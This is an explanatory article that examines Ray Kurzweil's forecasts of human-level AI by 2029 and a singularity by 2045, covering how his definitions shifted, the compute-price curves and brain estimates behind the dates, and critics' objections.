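# Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045

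## What Kurzweil predicts, and what was new in January 2026

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has for decades predicted when advances in artificial intelligence (AI) will happen. He began studying AI at MIT in 1965 under Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and later developed systems for text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis. He is Principal Researcher and AI Visionary at Google. His two best-known forecasts are that AI will match human intelligence by 2029 and that what he calls the singularity will occur around 2045. By then, he expects people to merge with AI, changing human capability too deeply for unenhanced minds to follow.

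The 2029 date comes from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and the 2045 date from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He kept both in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published on 25 June 2024. In January 2026, the American magazine *Popular Mechanics* reported that humans would reach the singularity within 19 years, a figure that came from subtracting the current year from the date Kurzweil had published two decades earlier. The meaning of the dates has changed, however, and that matters more than the headline because it determines what would count as Kurzweil being right.

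### Human-level AI by 2029

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950 as a practical replacement for the question of whether machines can think. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with some people, and may ask about anything. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one it is after a set time. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so how hard it is depends almost entirely on the rules. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and they wrote rules for a test that Kurzweil considers much harder than other versions.

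In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil treats conversation as a measure of general intelligence because he thinks a machine could pass a valid test only by mastering language and common sense as people have. He argues that a successful machine would have to hide much of its ability, since a program that instantly solved any mathematical problem would give itself away. He concludes that AI at this level will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. His argument does not establish this, because although a machine with superhuman skills would need to hide them, a machine could also fool judges without having such skills.

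Most people now call this milestone artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do what humans can do across all fields. People disagree about whether the "human" in that definition is an average person or the best expert in each field, and the answer can shift the arrival date by years. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI already existed. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that recent research papers concluded that it did not and proposed new ways to measure it.

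Kurzweil has moved towards the expert standard. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarises his interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on the *Moonshots* podcast, apparently from January 2026. According to the summary, he now thinks passing the Turing test requires an AI to match only an ordinary person, while human-level AI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. In the 2024 book, passing the test was the milestone, and he expected the expertise to come with it. The 2029 forecast can therefore be read in two ways, and AI could pass the Turing test well before it meets the expert standard.

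### Where the word "singularity" comes from

The idea of a singularity is older than Kurzweil's use of it. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, traces the term to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. According to Metavert's *The Singularity*, von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technological progress accelerating towards a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He was describing the pace of change in general, and the definition did not yet include thinking machines.

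In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for what he called an intelligence explosion. If someone built a machine that surpassed every human in every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good inferred that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. People in AI now call this process of machines designing better machines recursive self-improvement.

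The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's scenario in the 1980s. According to Time magazine, he told a NASA symposium in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge's scenario had no particular place for people once machines had overtaken them. Kahn (2026) writes in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil's "twist" was that humans would also transcend the limits of their bodies and brains by joining themselves to computers.

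The word "singularity" has two main senses. It can mean that machines improve themselves until people can no longer keep up, or that people keep up by merging with the machines. Kurzweil has always predicted both, but he has changed his mind about which one to call the singularity.

### What is supposed to happen in 2045

Kurzweil's questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, written to accompany the 2005 book, give his original definition in steps. He predicted that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then surpass it. Tiny robots would enter human bodies and brains, creating "an intimate merger" between people and their technology. He called this "just the precursor" to the singularity. Machine intelligence would also have access to its own design and improve itself in faster and faster cycles until unenhanced humans could not follow.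 He called that point the singularity. It is essentially Good's intelligence explosion, except that some of the minds involved are partly human.

He also predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In an article for *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) described the singularity more loosely, as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it would irreversibly alter human existence.

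In the 2024 book the order is different. AI passes the Turing test by 2029. During the 2030s, nanotechnology lets people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our higher thinking, to computers in the cloud. The machine part of each mind soon has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people have extended their minds "many millions-fold". Kurzweil had earlier treated this merger as a precursor to the Singularity, but here he writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity."

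This is partly a change of emphasis, since nanobots and brain links were already in the 2005 book and self-improving AI is still in the 2024 one. In both books, Kurzweil explains the name "singularity" by comparing the change to a black hole, because we cannot easily imagine life after it, just as we cannot easily see past a black hole's horizon. He warns in the 2024 book that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect the rate of change to become infinite, since exponential growth always stays finite.

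The 2005 and 2024 definitions of the singularity would need different evidence. Testing the 2005 definition in 2045 would mainly involve measuring how much machine intelligence the world had built that year and whether ordinary people could still follow technical progress. The 2024 definition requires somebody to have a working high-capacity connection between brain and computer. If AI far surpassed humans while brain implants remained a treatment for a few patients, the first forecast could succeed and the second would fail.

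The size of the promised change has shrunk too, while the date has stayed the same, though the figures do not all measure the same thing. If everyone alive had a mind ten million times as capable as today, humanity's total intelligence would be ten million times its present level. That is a hundredth of what Kurzweil said in 2005 that machines would add in one year. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes a statement from his time as a director of engineering at Google, in which he already defined the singularity by the merger but still spoke of multiplying intelligence a billionfold. By the time of his interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, before the 2024 book appeared, he was saying "many millions fold". The title of the *Moonshots* episode includes "Intelligence 1000x", but a podcast title is weak evidence that the guest has revised his own estimate to a thousandfold.

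The difference between the two senses also explains why so many people could announce in 2026 that the singularity had begun, even though humans had not merged with machines. Elon Musk said so in January. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year, using Vinge's idea of scientific progress too fast for humans to keep up with. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a July interview in which Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now, like, in the singularity". In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", an earlier stage than the one he had declared in July. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

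These statements do little to test the 2045 forecast. If Musk and Altman are right that progress is moving faster than people can understand it, Kurzweil's 2005 definition may have been partly met almost two decades early. That would not affect his 2024 definition, which is about what happens to human brains.

### The *Popular Mechanics* article

The article that put the singularity 19 years away is by Darren Orf, a freelance science writer, and had two earlier versions. *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 21 Years* dates from August 2024, two months after Kurzweil's book. By July 2025 the headline had become *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (Orf, 2025), and in mid-December a marketing blog reposted that version as Popular Mechanics' *Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025). The August 2024 text and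 the December repost both open with the observation that nobody becomes a world-renowned futurist by making safe predictions. A few weeks after the repost, the number was 19. Each headline has the right number of years to 2045, but gives the impression that a scientist has just made the prediction.

The Croatian newspaper *Glas Slavonije* reprinted the latest version in full in November 2026 as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026). Its sources are the 2024 book, a TED talk and a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*. In the interview, Kurzweil says that people will combine natural and cybernetic intelligence, and that by 2045 they will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. This was news in 2024, when PC Gamer put the millionfold figure in its headline about the interview. Orf also writes that Kurzweil stands by his "five-year" prediction of AGI, as he said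 in the TED talk, but that phrase was out of date by 2026, when the forecast had three years left.

Orf also cites two other Oxford thinkers, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed the future of AI in July 2024. Both seemed to regard some kind of synthesis of humans and AI as inevitable, and du Sautoy told the magazine he thought we were heading for "a hybrid future". This supports a much weaker claim than Kurzweil's, because one can expect people and AI to become closely entangled without believing in nanobots in the capillaries, a millionfold gain in intelligence or a singularity by 2045.

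Orf ends the article by asserting that there is currently no evidence against the prediction, but he gives the reader no way to check this. He mentions that Kurzweil based the 2029 date on a level of computing power he thought sufficient for human-level AI, but does not compare that level with what computers cost or can do now. He also reports no experiment on joining a brain to a machine. The article is a fair enough introduction to what Kurzweil believes, but it adds no evidence beyond the book's about whether the singularity is 19 years away.

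Other outlets presented Kurzweil's old forecast as new. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian story published by itmania.hu on 24 September 2026 with an embedded *Popular Mechanics* Facebook post, opens by announcing that Kurzweil has made another bold prediction. A careful reader could work out that the prediction was not new, because the story also says he made the 2029 forecast in 1999. It cautions that the millionfold increase in human intelligence is a forecast with no scientific proof behind it.

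### What Kurzweil has said since the book

Kurzweil did make a statement at about the time of the January article, in the *Moonshots* interview. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He disagreed with Musk, who he said expected AGI in 2026. Kurzweil thought many things that year would remind people of AGI but not really convince them. He said they might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and he expected the matter to be settled by 2029. He also kept his 2045 date for the singularity.

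This is a little less confident about timing than what he told Science Friday while promoting the book, which was that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2029 and that he was sticking with 2045. It also adds a distinction that the original forecast lacked, between when a machine reaches a level of ability and when people accept that it has. Because people agree so little on what AGI means, acceptance could easily come years later, and a forecaster who can choose between the two dates afterwards has a lot of room to claim the forecast was right.

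His later remarks in 2026 did not change the two dates. In July he predicted that ageing would be defeated by 2032 (Gefen, 2026, *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*). In November he discussed the merger in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, a company working on brain–computer interfaces. He argued that AI is already an extension of the people who made it, because "it did not come from Mars", and that this extension will keep growing exponentially, but he gave no timeline.

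## How the two dates were calculated

Kurzweil based both forecasts on the price of computing. He fitted a curve to the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 had bought during the twentieth century and extended it into the twenty-first. He then noted when the curve reached his estimates for one human brain and for all human brains together. He added time for the software to get to 2029. The 2045 date also depended on his judgment of how much machine intelligence would amount to a singularity, which can't be determined from computing prices.

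### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the curve with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents it as a property of evolution in general, both biological and technological. Each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so the pace keeps rising. In computing, for example, engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the previous generation.

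The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts this into equations. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

The second is that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

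Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting level. V grows exponentially with W, and both double at regular intervals.

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because his equation only adds the effects of innovations. He argues that innovations usually multiply each other's effects, so that a better way of wiring chips and a faster algorithm each raise V by some factor. He offers little support for the second assumption beyond the observation that knowledge is cumulative. Nobody has a unit for W, so nobody can check either equation directly. The evidence for them is that they produce a curve of roughly the right shape.

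The simple version did not quite have the right shape. Kurzweil had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His line bent upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. To account for the bend he added a second loop: as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it. If spending N also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, then

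dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

and the solution is

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

This is double exponential growth. The exponent is itself growing exponentially, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

None of these equations includes a term for a particular kind of machine. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the technology nears its physical limits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argues that computing had already moved through five technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits), with a new one taking over each time the old one reached its limits. His case for extending the curve past the limits of today's chips rests on those four transitions.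 He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth technology.

A small change to the equations would produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. Suppose knowledge grew in proportion to its own square, dW/dt = W². Starting from 1, it would reach 2 after half a unit of time, 4 after three quarters and 8 after seven eighths, and it would exceed every finite level before one full unit had passed. Kurzweil shows in the appendix that the same happens with any power above one. The solution of dW/dt = Wᵃ is proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a−1)), which becomes infinite at time T, and T comes sooner when a is larger.

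He rejects this kind of growth because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thinks the price data fit a double exponential. In place of a power of W, he proposes an extra term, W multiplied by its own logarithm. His analogy is a network like the internet, where doubling the number of users makes the network more useful to each of them, but less than twice as useful. The resulting equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, again gives a double exponential. Kurzweil writes the solution as exp(eᵗ), though strictly it is exp(eᵗ − 1), which has the same shape. In his account even the whole universe has a limit, which the book's *Epilogue* puts at about 10⁹⁰ cps.

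When growth is a power of W, the equation breaks down in a particular year, T. A double exponential keeps getting steeper but has no such year. To get a date, Kurzweil therefore had to choose a level of computing power that mattered and look up when the curve would reach it.

### The curve

The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

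where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and (year − 1900)/100 is simply the number of centuries since 1900. For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or about one calculation a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or 2.5 billion cps.

For 2023, raise 3.4 to the power 1.23, which gives 4.505. Multiply by 6 to get 27.03, and subtract 11 to get 16.03. So $1,000 should have bought slightly more than 10¹⁶ cps in 2023, and 10¹⁶ is Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one brain. For 2049 the same steps give 10^26.16. He takes humanity to be ten billion brains, which comes to 10²⁶ cps, so in about 2049 $1,000 should buy the equivalent of everybody. The formula gives these values and doubling times:

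| Year | Cps per $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The forecast's risky assumption is in the right-hand column. Kurzweil assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking for another half-century, from 14 months to eight. Over that period, this produces far more growth than a constant 14-month doubling time would.

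The curve has the same form as the equations, but the two fit together less well than they seem to. In the model, growth in spending makes the curve bend, and the actual bend implies that spending grows by about 1.2 per cent a year. Yet in the third chapter of the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected annual spending on computing to rise from over $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which is nearly 10 per cent a year. If spending drove the acceleration in the way the equations describe, the curve would bend far more sharply than it does. The formula is better treated as a description of past prices, and the law of accelerating returns as a possible explanation for them.

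Kurzweil's 2001 essay also includes a condition that he left out of the 2005 appendix. His figures for 2000 onwards assumed that computers would mostly do the kind of calculation found in neural networks, which he thought specialised circuits could do at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. He reckoned that a factor of 100 was worth about six years. Comparing the curve with the price of a general-purpose computer therefore requires an adjustment, which would move the $1,000 brain from 2023 to about 2029.

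### 2029: hardware first, then software

Kurzweil gave three different dates for the $1,000 brain, so the date was less settled than the formula makes it look. In his questions and answers on the 2005 book, he said that 10¹⁶ cps would cost around $1,000 by 2020. The appendix gives 2023, and the book's third chapter gives 2025, based on a chart. He got from 2025 to 2020 by allowing for two shortcuts. Chips built for one repetitive job could be a thousand times better value, which he thought would save about eight years, and idle computers on the internet could supply another factor of 100 or 1,000.

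Kurzweil then allowed about ten years for software. He has always said that human-level AI needs enough hardware, but that hardware alone is not sufficient. Neuroscience gave him a reason to think that the software would follow soon after. His preferred method was to reverse-engineer the brain by scanning it in enough detail to work out its methods, and then to use those methods in machines. The 2001 essay describes slicing and scanning a frozen brain, and later sending nanobots through the capillaries to scan a living one from inside.

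To justify the timing, Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of scanning data were both doubling every year. Researchers were turning the data into working models of brain regions soon after they got it, and had already modelled a couple of dozen. He concluded that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) expected a complete map of the brain and mathematical models of every region within 30 years, "possibly much sooner". By 2005 he called the mid-2020s a conservative date for the models, and expected both hardware and software to be ready by the end of that decade. His Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) gives the same sequence, with a $1,000 computer matching the brain around 2020 and people largely mastering the software of intelligence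 by 2029.

The ten years for software are the weakest part of the calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a 2015 reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast without measuring its progress in years or comparing it with that of hardware. Doubling the scanning data may not double understanding, and even if understanding does double every year, we would still need to know how many doublings remain. Kurzweil first published the 2029 date in 1999, so the 2005 book was explaining a date he already had. In the 1980s he had said only that machines would match human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050.

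Software did improve very quickly, but today's leading AI systems learned from huge quantities of text and other data rather than being copied from a scanned brain. Kurzweil's 2001 essay also describes training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read the world's books and journals. He expected machines to be able to read for themselves by the 2010s. But he called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling approach, and his timetable for software depended on it.

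The change of route also changes what we should count. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to learn how, a billion times as many. Training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. This partly supports Kurzweil's forecast, because cheaper computing can help produce the software as well as run it. But it also means that the date when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain has is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The amount a company can spend on a single training run matters more, and none of his calculations for 2029 includes it.

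Kurzweil's own account of the 2029 date has become simpler over the years. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had estimated that matching people would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that the trend would reach that level in 2029. This version omits the decade for software, leaving only a hardware forecast with a different number.

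### 2045: a billion times all human brains

The 2045 date comes from a few paragraphs in the third chapter of the 2005 book. AI Impacts sets out the argument in steps, which come down to this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
2. The world will be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing by then. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ cps.
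3. All living human brains together also come to about 10²⁶ cps.
4. This will not yet be the singularity, because it will not have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. A year's new machines will then add 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and that will be profound enough.

The arithmetic in step 5 is right, but its price for computing does not come from the curve fitted in the appendix. For 2045 that curve gives 10^24.4 cps per $1,000, about a fortieth of the 10^26 cps used in step 5. With $1 trillion of spending, the machines built that year would have about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains. They would reach a billion times the capacity of all human brains only when $1,000 buys 10^26 cps, which on the curve is around 2049. The third chapter contains both versions, since a few pages before the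 2045 calculation Kurzweil expects $1,000 of computing to exceed all human brains by 2050.

Steps 1 and 5 are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps takes 30 doublings, or one every five months between, say, 2032 and 2045. The curve averages one every nine months over those years. The chapter's figures are well below the curve in the early 2030s, when the curve has already passed 10¹⁹, and well above it by the mid-2040s.

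A four-year gap is small for a forecast made 40 years ahead, and it is easy to close. If spending on computing reached $10 trillion a year, the billion-fold level would come in 2046. If specialised chips gave even a twentieth of the thousandfold saving that Kurzweil claimed for them, it would come by 2045. The curve cannot predict the singularity to the year, however. Kurzweil's earlier estimate in the Edge talk, just before the middle of the century, is about as precise as the method allows. In Scientific American in 2008, he moved the year when $1,000 of computing would match all human brains to 2055, give or take a year or two. With the same $1 trillion of spending, annual production would also reach the billion-fold level that year, so by his own criterion the singularity had slipped ten years, though he still gives the date as 2045.

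The larger problem is the choice of a billion as the threshold. AI Impacts observes that it is unclear why a world that adds one humanity's worth of computing every year would not already be profoundly disrupted, or why the disruption should wait until it adds a billion times as much. The date depends heavily on this threshold. With spending of $1 trillion a year and Kurzweil's curve, new machines match all human brains in about 2026, then reach a thousand times that level in 2034, a million times in 2042 and a billion times in 2049. With the same curve and brain estimate, a thousandfold threshold would put the singularity 15 years earlier. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened. That seems the fairest reading, and it would make 2045 a latest date for the singularity more than an expected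 one.

AI Impacts also identifies some smaller gaps in the argument. Kurzweil compares the computing capacity built in a single year with that of all human brains, when he should use the total computing capacity in existence. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also argues that machines would have advantages over brains of equal capacity, because they can share what they learn, remember it accurately and run at full power all the time. Those are real advantages, but they do not show that a particular machine would be better overall. A machine with a billion brains' worth of hardware and mediocre software might not be. The 2045 calculation assumes that the software problem is solved in the 2020s.

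Kurzweil's 2024 definition of the singularity, in which minds are extended "many millions-fold", does not require the factor of a billion. The curve's figure of 24 million for 2045 is about right if everyone gets an equal share of the new machines. Computing on this scale would make merging minds with machines affordable, but it would not provide the technology to connect machines to brains.

### How much computing a brain needs

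The calculations so far depend on an estimate of the brain's computing speed, and Kurzweil has used several. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* reaches a similar total, 10¹⁶ operations per second, by multiplying about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, by about ten impulses per second at each. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Merkle assumes ten times as many connections as Kurzweil, each working at a twentieth of the speed.

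For the 2005 book he used a different method. He started with the computing needed to imitate parts of the nervous system that engineers could already imitate, and scaled it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that reproducing the retina's image processing would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that piece of retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Work on locating sounds also led to about 10¹⁴, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum led to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. He thought simulating the complicated behaviour of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹, but that only someone trying to copy a particular person's mind would want to do this.

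Carlsmith's report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is a much more thorough attempt at the same question. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- working out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks;
- scaling up from a part that machines can already imitate, as Kurzweil did;
- using the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling, since physics puts a minimum energy cost on erasing information;
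- looking at how much information the brain moves around, a method he discusses only briefly.

Joe Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are basic arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. This unit is close enough to Kurzweil's calculations per second (cps) for a comparison in powers of ten. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent.

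Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is well within Carlsmith's range, towards the cautious end. Carlsmith gives less weight to the method behind it, though, because he is unsure how much computing it would take to imitate the retina fully and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He bases his range mainly on modelling the brain's mechanisms. He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that all these numbers are rough. They cover only the speed of calculation, and a real machine would also need enough memory and the ability to move data fast enough.

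Kurzweil may have meant the trillion in the Science Friday interview as a figure per dollar, because he had just been quoting prices that way and gave the latest as 135 billion. At a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ cps, which is Carlsmith's middle figure, and the trend would need about three more doublings to get there. This reading makes better sense of his remark that the trend was right on track for 2029. Taken literally, a trillion is 10¹² cps, which is a ten-thousandth of the 2005 estimate and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. On the 2005 curve, $1,000 reached that level in about 2010, so it could not explain a date of 2029. He was speaking loosely in either case, since he described the growth since 1939 as 75-quadrillionfold but gave two prices that differ by a factor of about 19 quadrillion.

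The table shows when the 2005 curve would reach each estimate. The last column keeps Kurzweil's assumptions of ten billion people and $1 trillion in annual spending.

| Estimate for one brain | Cps | $1,000 buys one brain | A year's machines equal a billion times all brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil in 2024, taken literally | 10¹² | 2010 | 2039 |
| Carlsmith, bottom of plausible range | 10¹³ | 2013 | 2042 |
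| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 2046 |
| Kurzweil in 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2049 |
| Kurzweil in 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2024 | 2049 |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2051 |
| Kurzweil in 2005, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2055 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 2037 | 2059 |

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of ten thousand, which moves the first date by 13 years and the second by nine. Kurzweil made the same point in 2005, when he wrote that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years. He is right if his curve holds. The brain estimate matters less than the choice of a billion as the threshold, though it is the part of his argument that people question most often.

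It matters even less for 2029, because having enough hardware to match a brain did not produce human-level AI. Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. That is above the top of Carlsmith's plausible range and 40 times Kurzweil's figure, but no AI system of the time came close to matching people across the full range of tasks.

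The reassurance about errors holds only if growth keeps accelerating. The graph in Kurzweil's 2024 book, which runs from 1939 to 2023, no longer bends upwards. He describes the line as roughly straight and gives a doubling time of about 16 months, longer than the 14 months that the old curve had for 2000. This is a large change to the forecast, though he does not present it as one. At a steady 16 months, a thousandfold error would delay the date by 13 years. If $1,000 did buy 10¹⁶ cps in 2023, as on the old curve, and the price then improved at the new rate, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy about ten thousand times the capacity of all human brains. The billion-fold level that led Kurzweil to choose 2045 would arrive in about 2067.

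## Arguments that exponential computing does not lead to a singularity

Kurzweil's calculation assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper at roughly its past rate, and that cheaper computing will lead to more intelligence. Critics have disputed both assumptions since at least 2001. Most of their arguments are against the law of accelerating returns, and several do not apply to another route to a singularity, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI.

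### Curves that level off

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a curve can fit past growth very well and still be a poor guide to how long the growth will last. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and grew exponentially or even faster for much of the century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which continued growth of this kind would make the population infinite by 2026. A 2019 United Nations projection instead has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

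The forecaster Theodore Modis makes the same objection using evidence that Kurzweil relied on. In 2002, Modis drew on thirteen sources to compile 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil plotted the data behind them in his 2005 book to show that the gaps between great events were shrinking. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis treats the milestones as equally important and assumes that a milestone added more complexity if the next one followed sooner. He then fits an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is a type of S-curve, to the result.

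Both curves fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent point. They differ enormously about the future:

| Milestone | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis says that none of the five milestones on the exponential schedule arrived, and concludes that the pace of change has peaked. This is good evidence against the exponential curve, but Kurzweil never forecast from that curve. Each gap between its milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of milestones would have arrived by about the end of 2021, more than twenty years before his date for the singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) had also told the writer Kevin Kelly that nobody could validly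 extend his main milestone graph into the future, and that its only purpose was to show past acceleration.

The logistic curve is no more reliable. Modis's fit puts the world 50.1 per cent of the way up the curve in about 1990, just where growth on an S-curve begins to slow. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so his estimate of the ceiling depends heavily on the last few data points. The result also depends on his judgement that nothing in the past 25 years compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Counting modern AI as a milestone would give a different answer.

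Kurzweil's main reply to the S-curve objection is that a new technology takes over when the old one stalls. But he wrote in his response to Kelly that anyone extending an exponential has to make sure that the technologies needed to continue it "are available and will not saturate", so his reply fails if no such technology is available. Sustaining past exponential growth also became more expensive. Thorstad cites a study by Bloom and colleagues which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law survived because the industry spent vastly more on research. Theory can't settle whether that can continue, and prices since 2005 are a better test.

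### A law or a story about history

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil extends his law beyond computers to the formation of the first chemical structures, life, brains and technology, ending with intelligence spreading through the universe. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini object that this is a view about where history is going, which no data on microchips could establish. They contrast it with Nick Bostrom's more modest position that a radical transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny", which implies that neither condition could fail.

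They also describe an earlier forecast that gives reason for caution. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal output. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Other critics suspect that Kurzweil chose milestones that suited his argument. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re*, asks whether Kurzweil was playing connect-the-dots with arbitrarily selected events. The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, reports a colleague's suspicion that the selection favours Kurzweil's point. Even Hutter (2012), a computer scientist who takes the singularity seriously, tells readers of *Can Intelligence Explode?* to be wary of how Kurzweil selects data.

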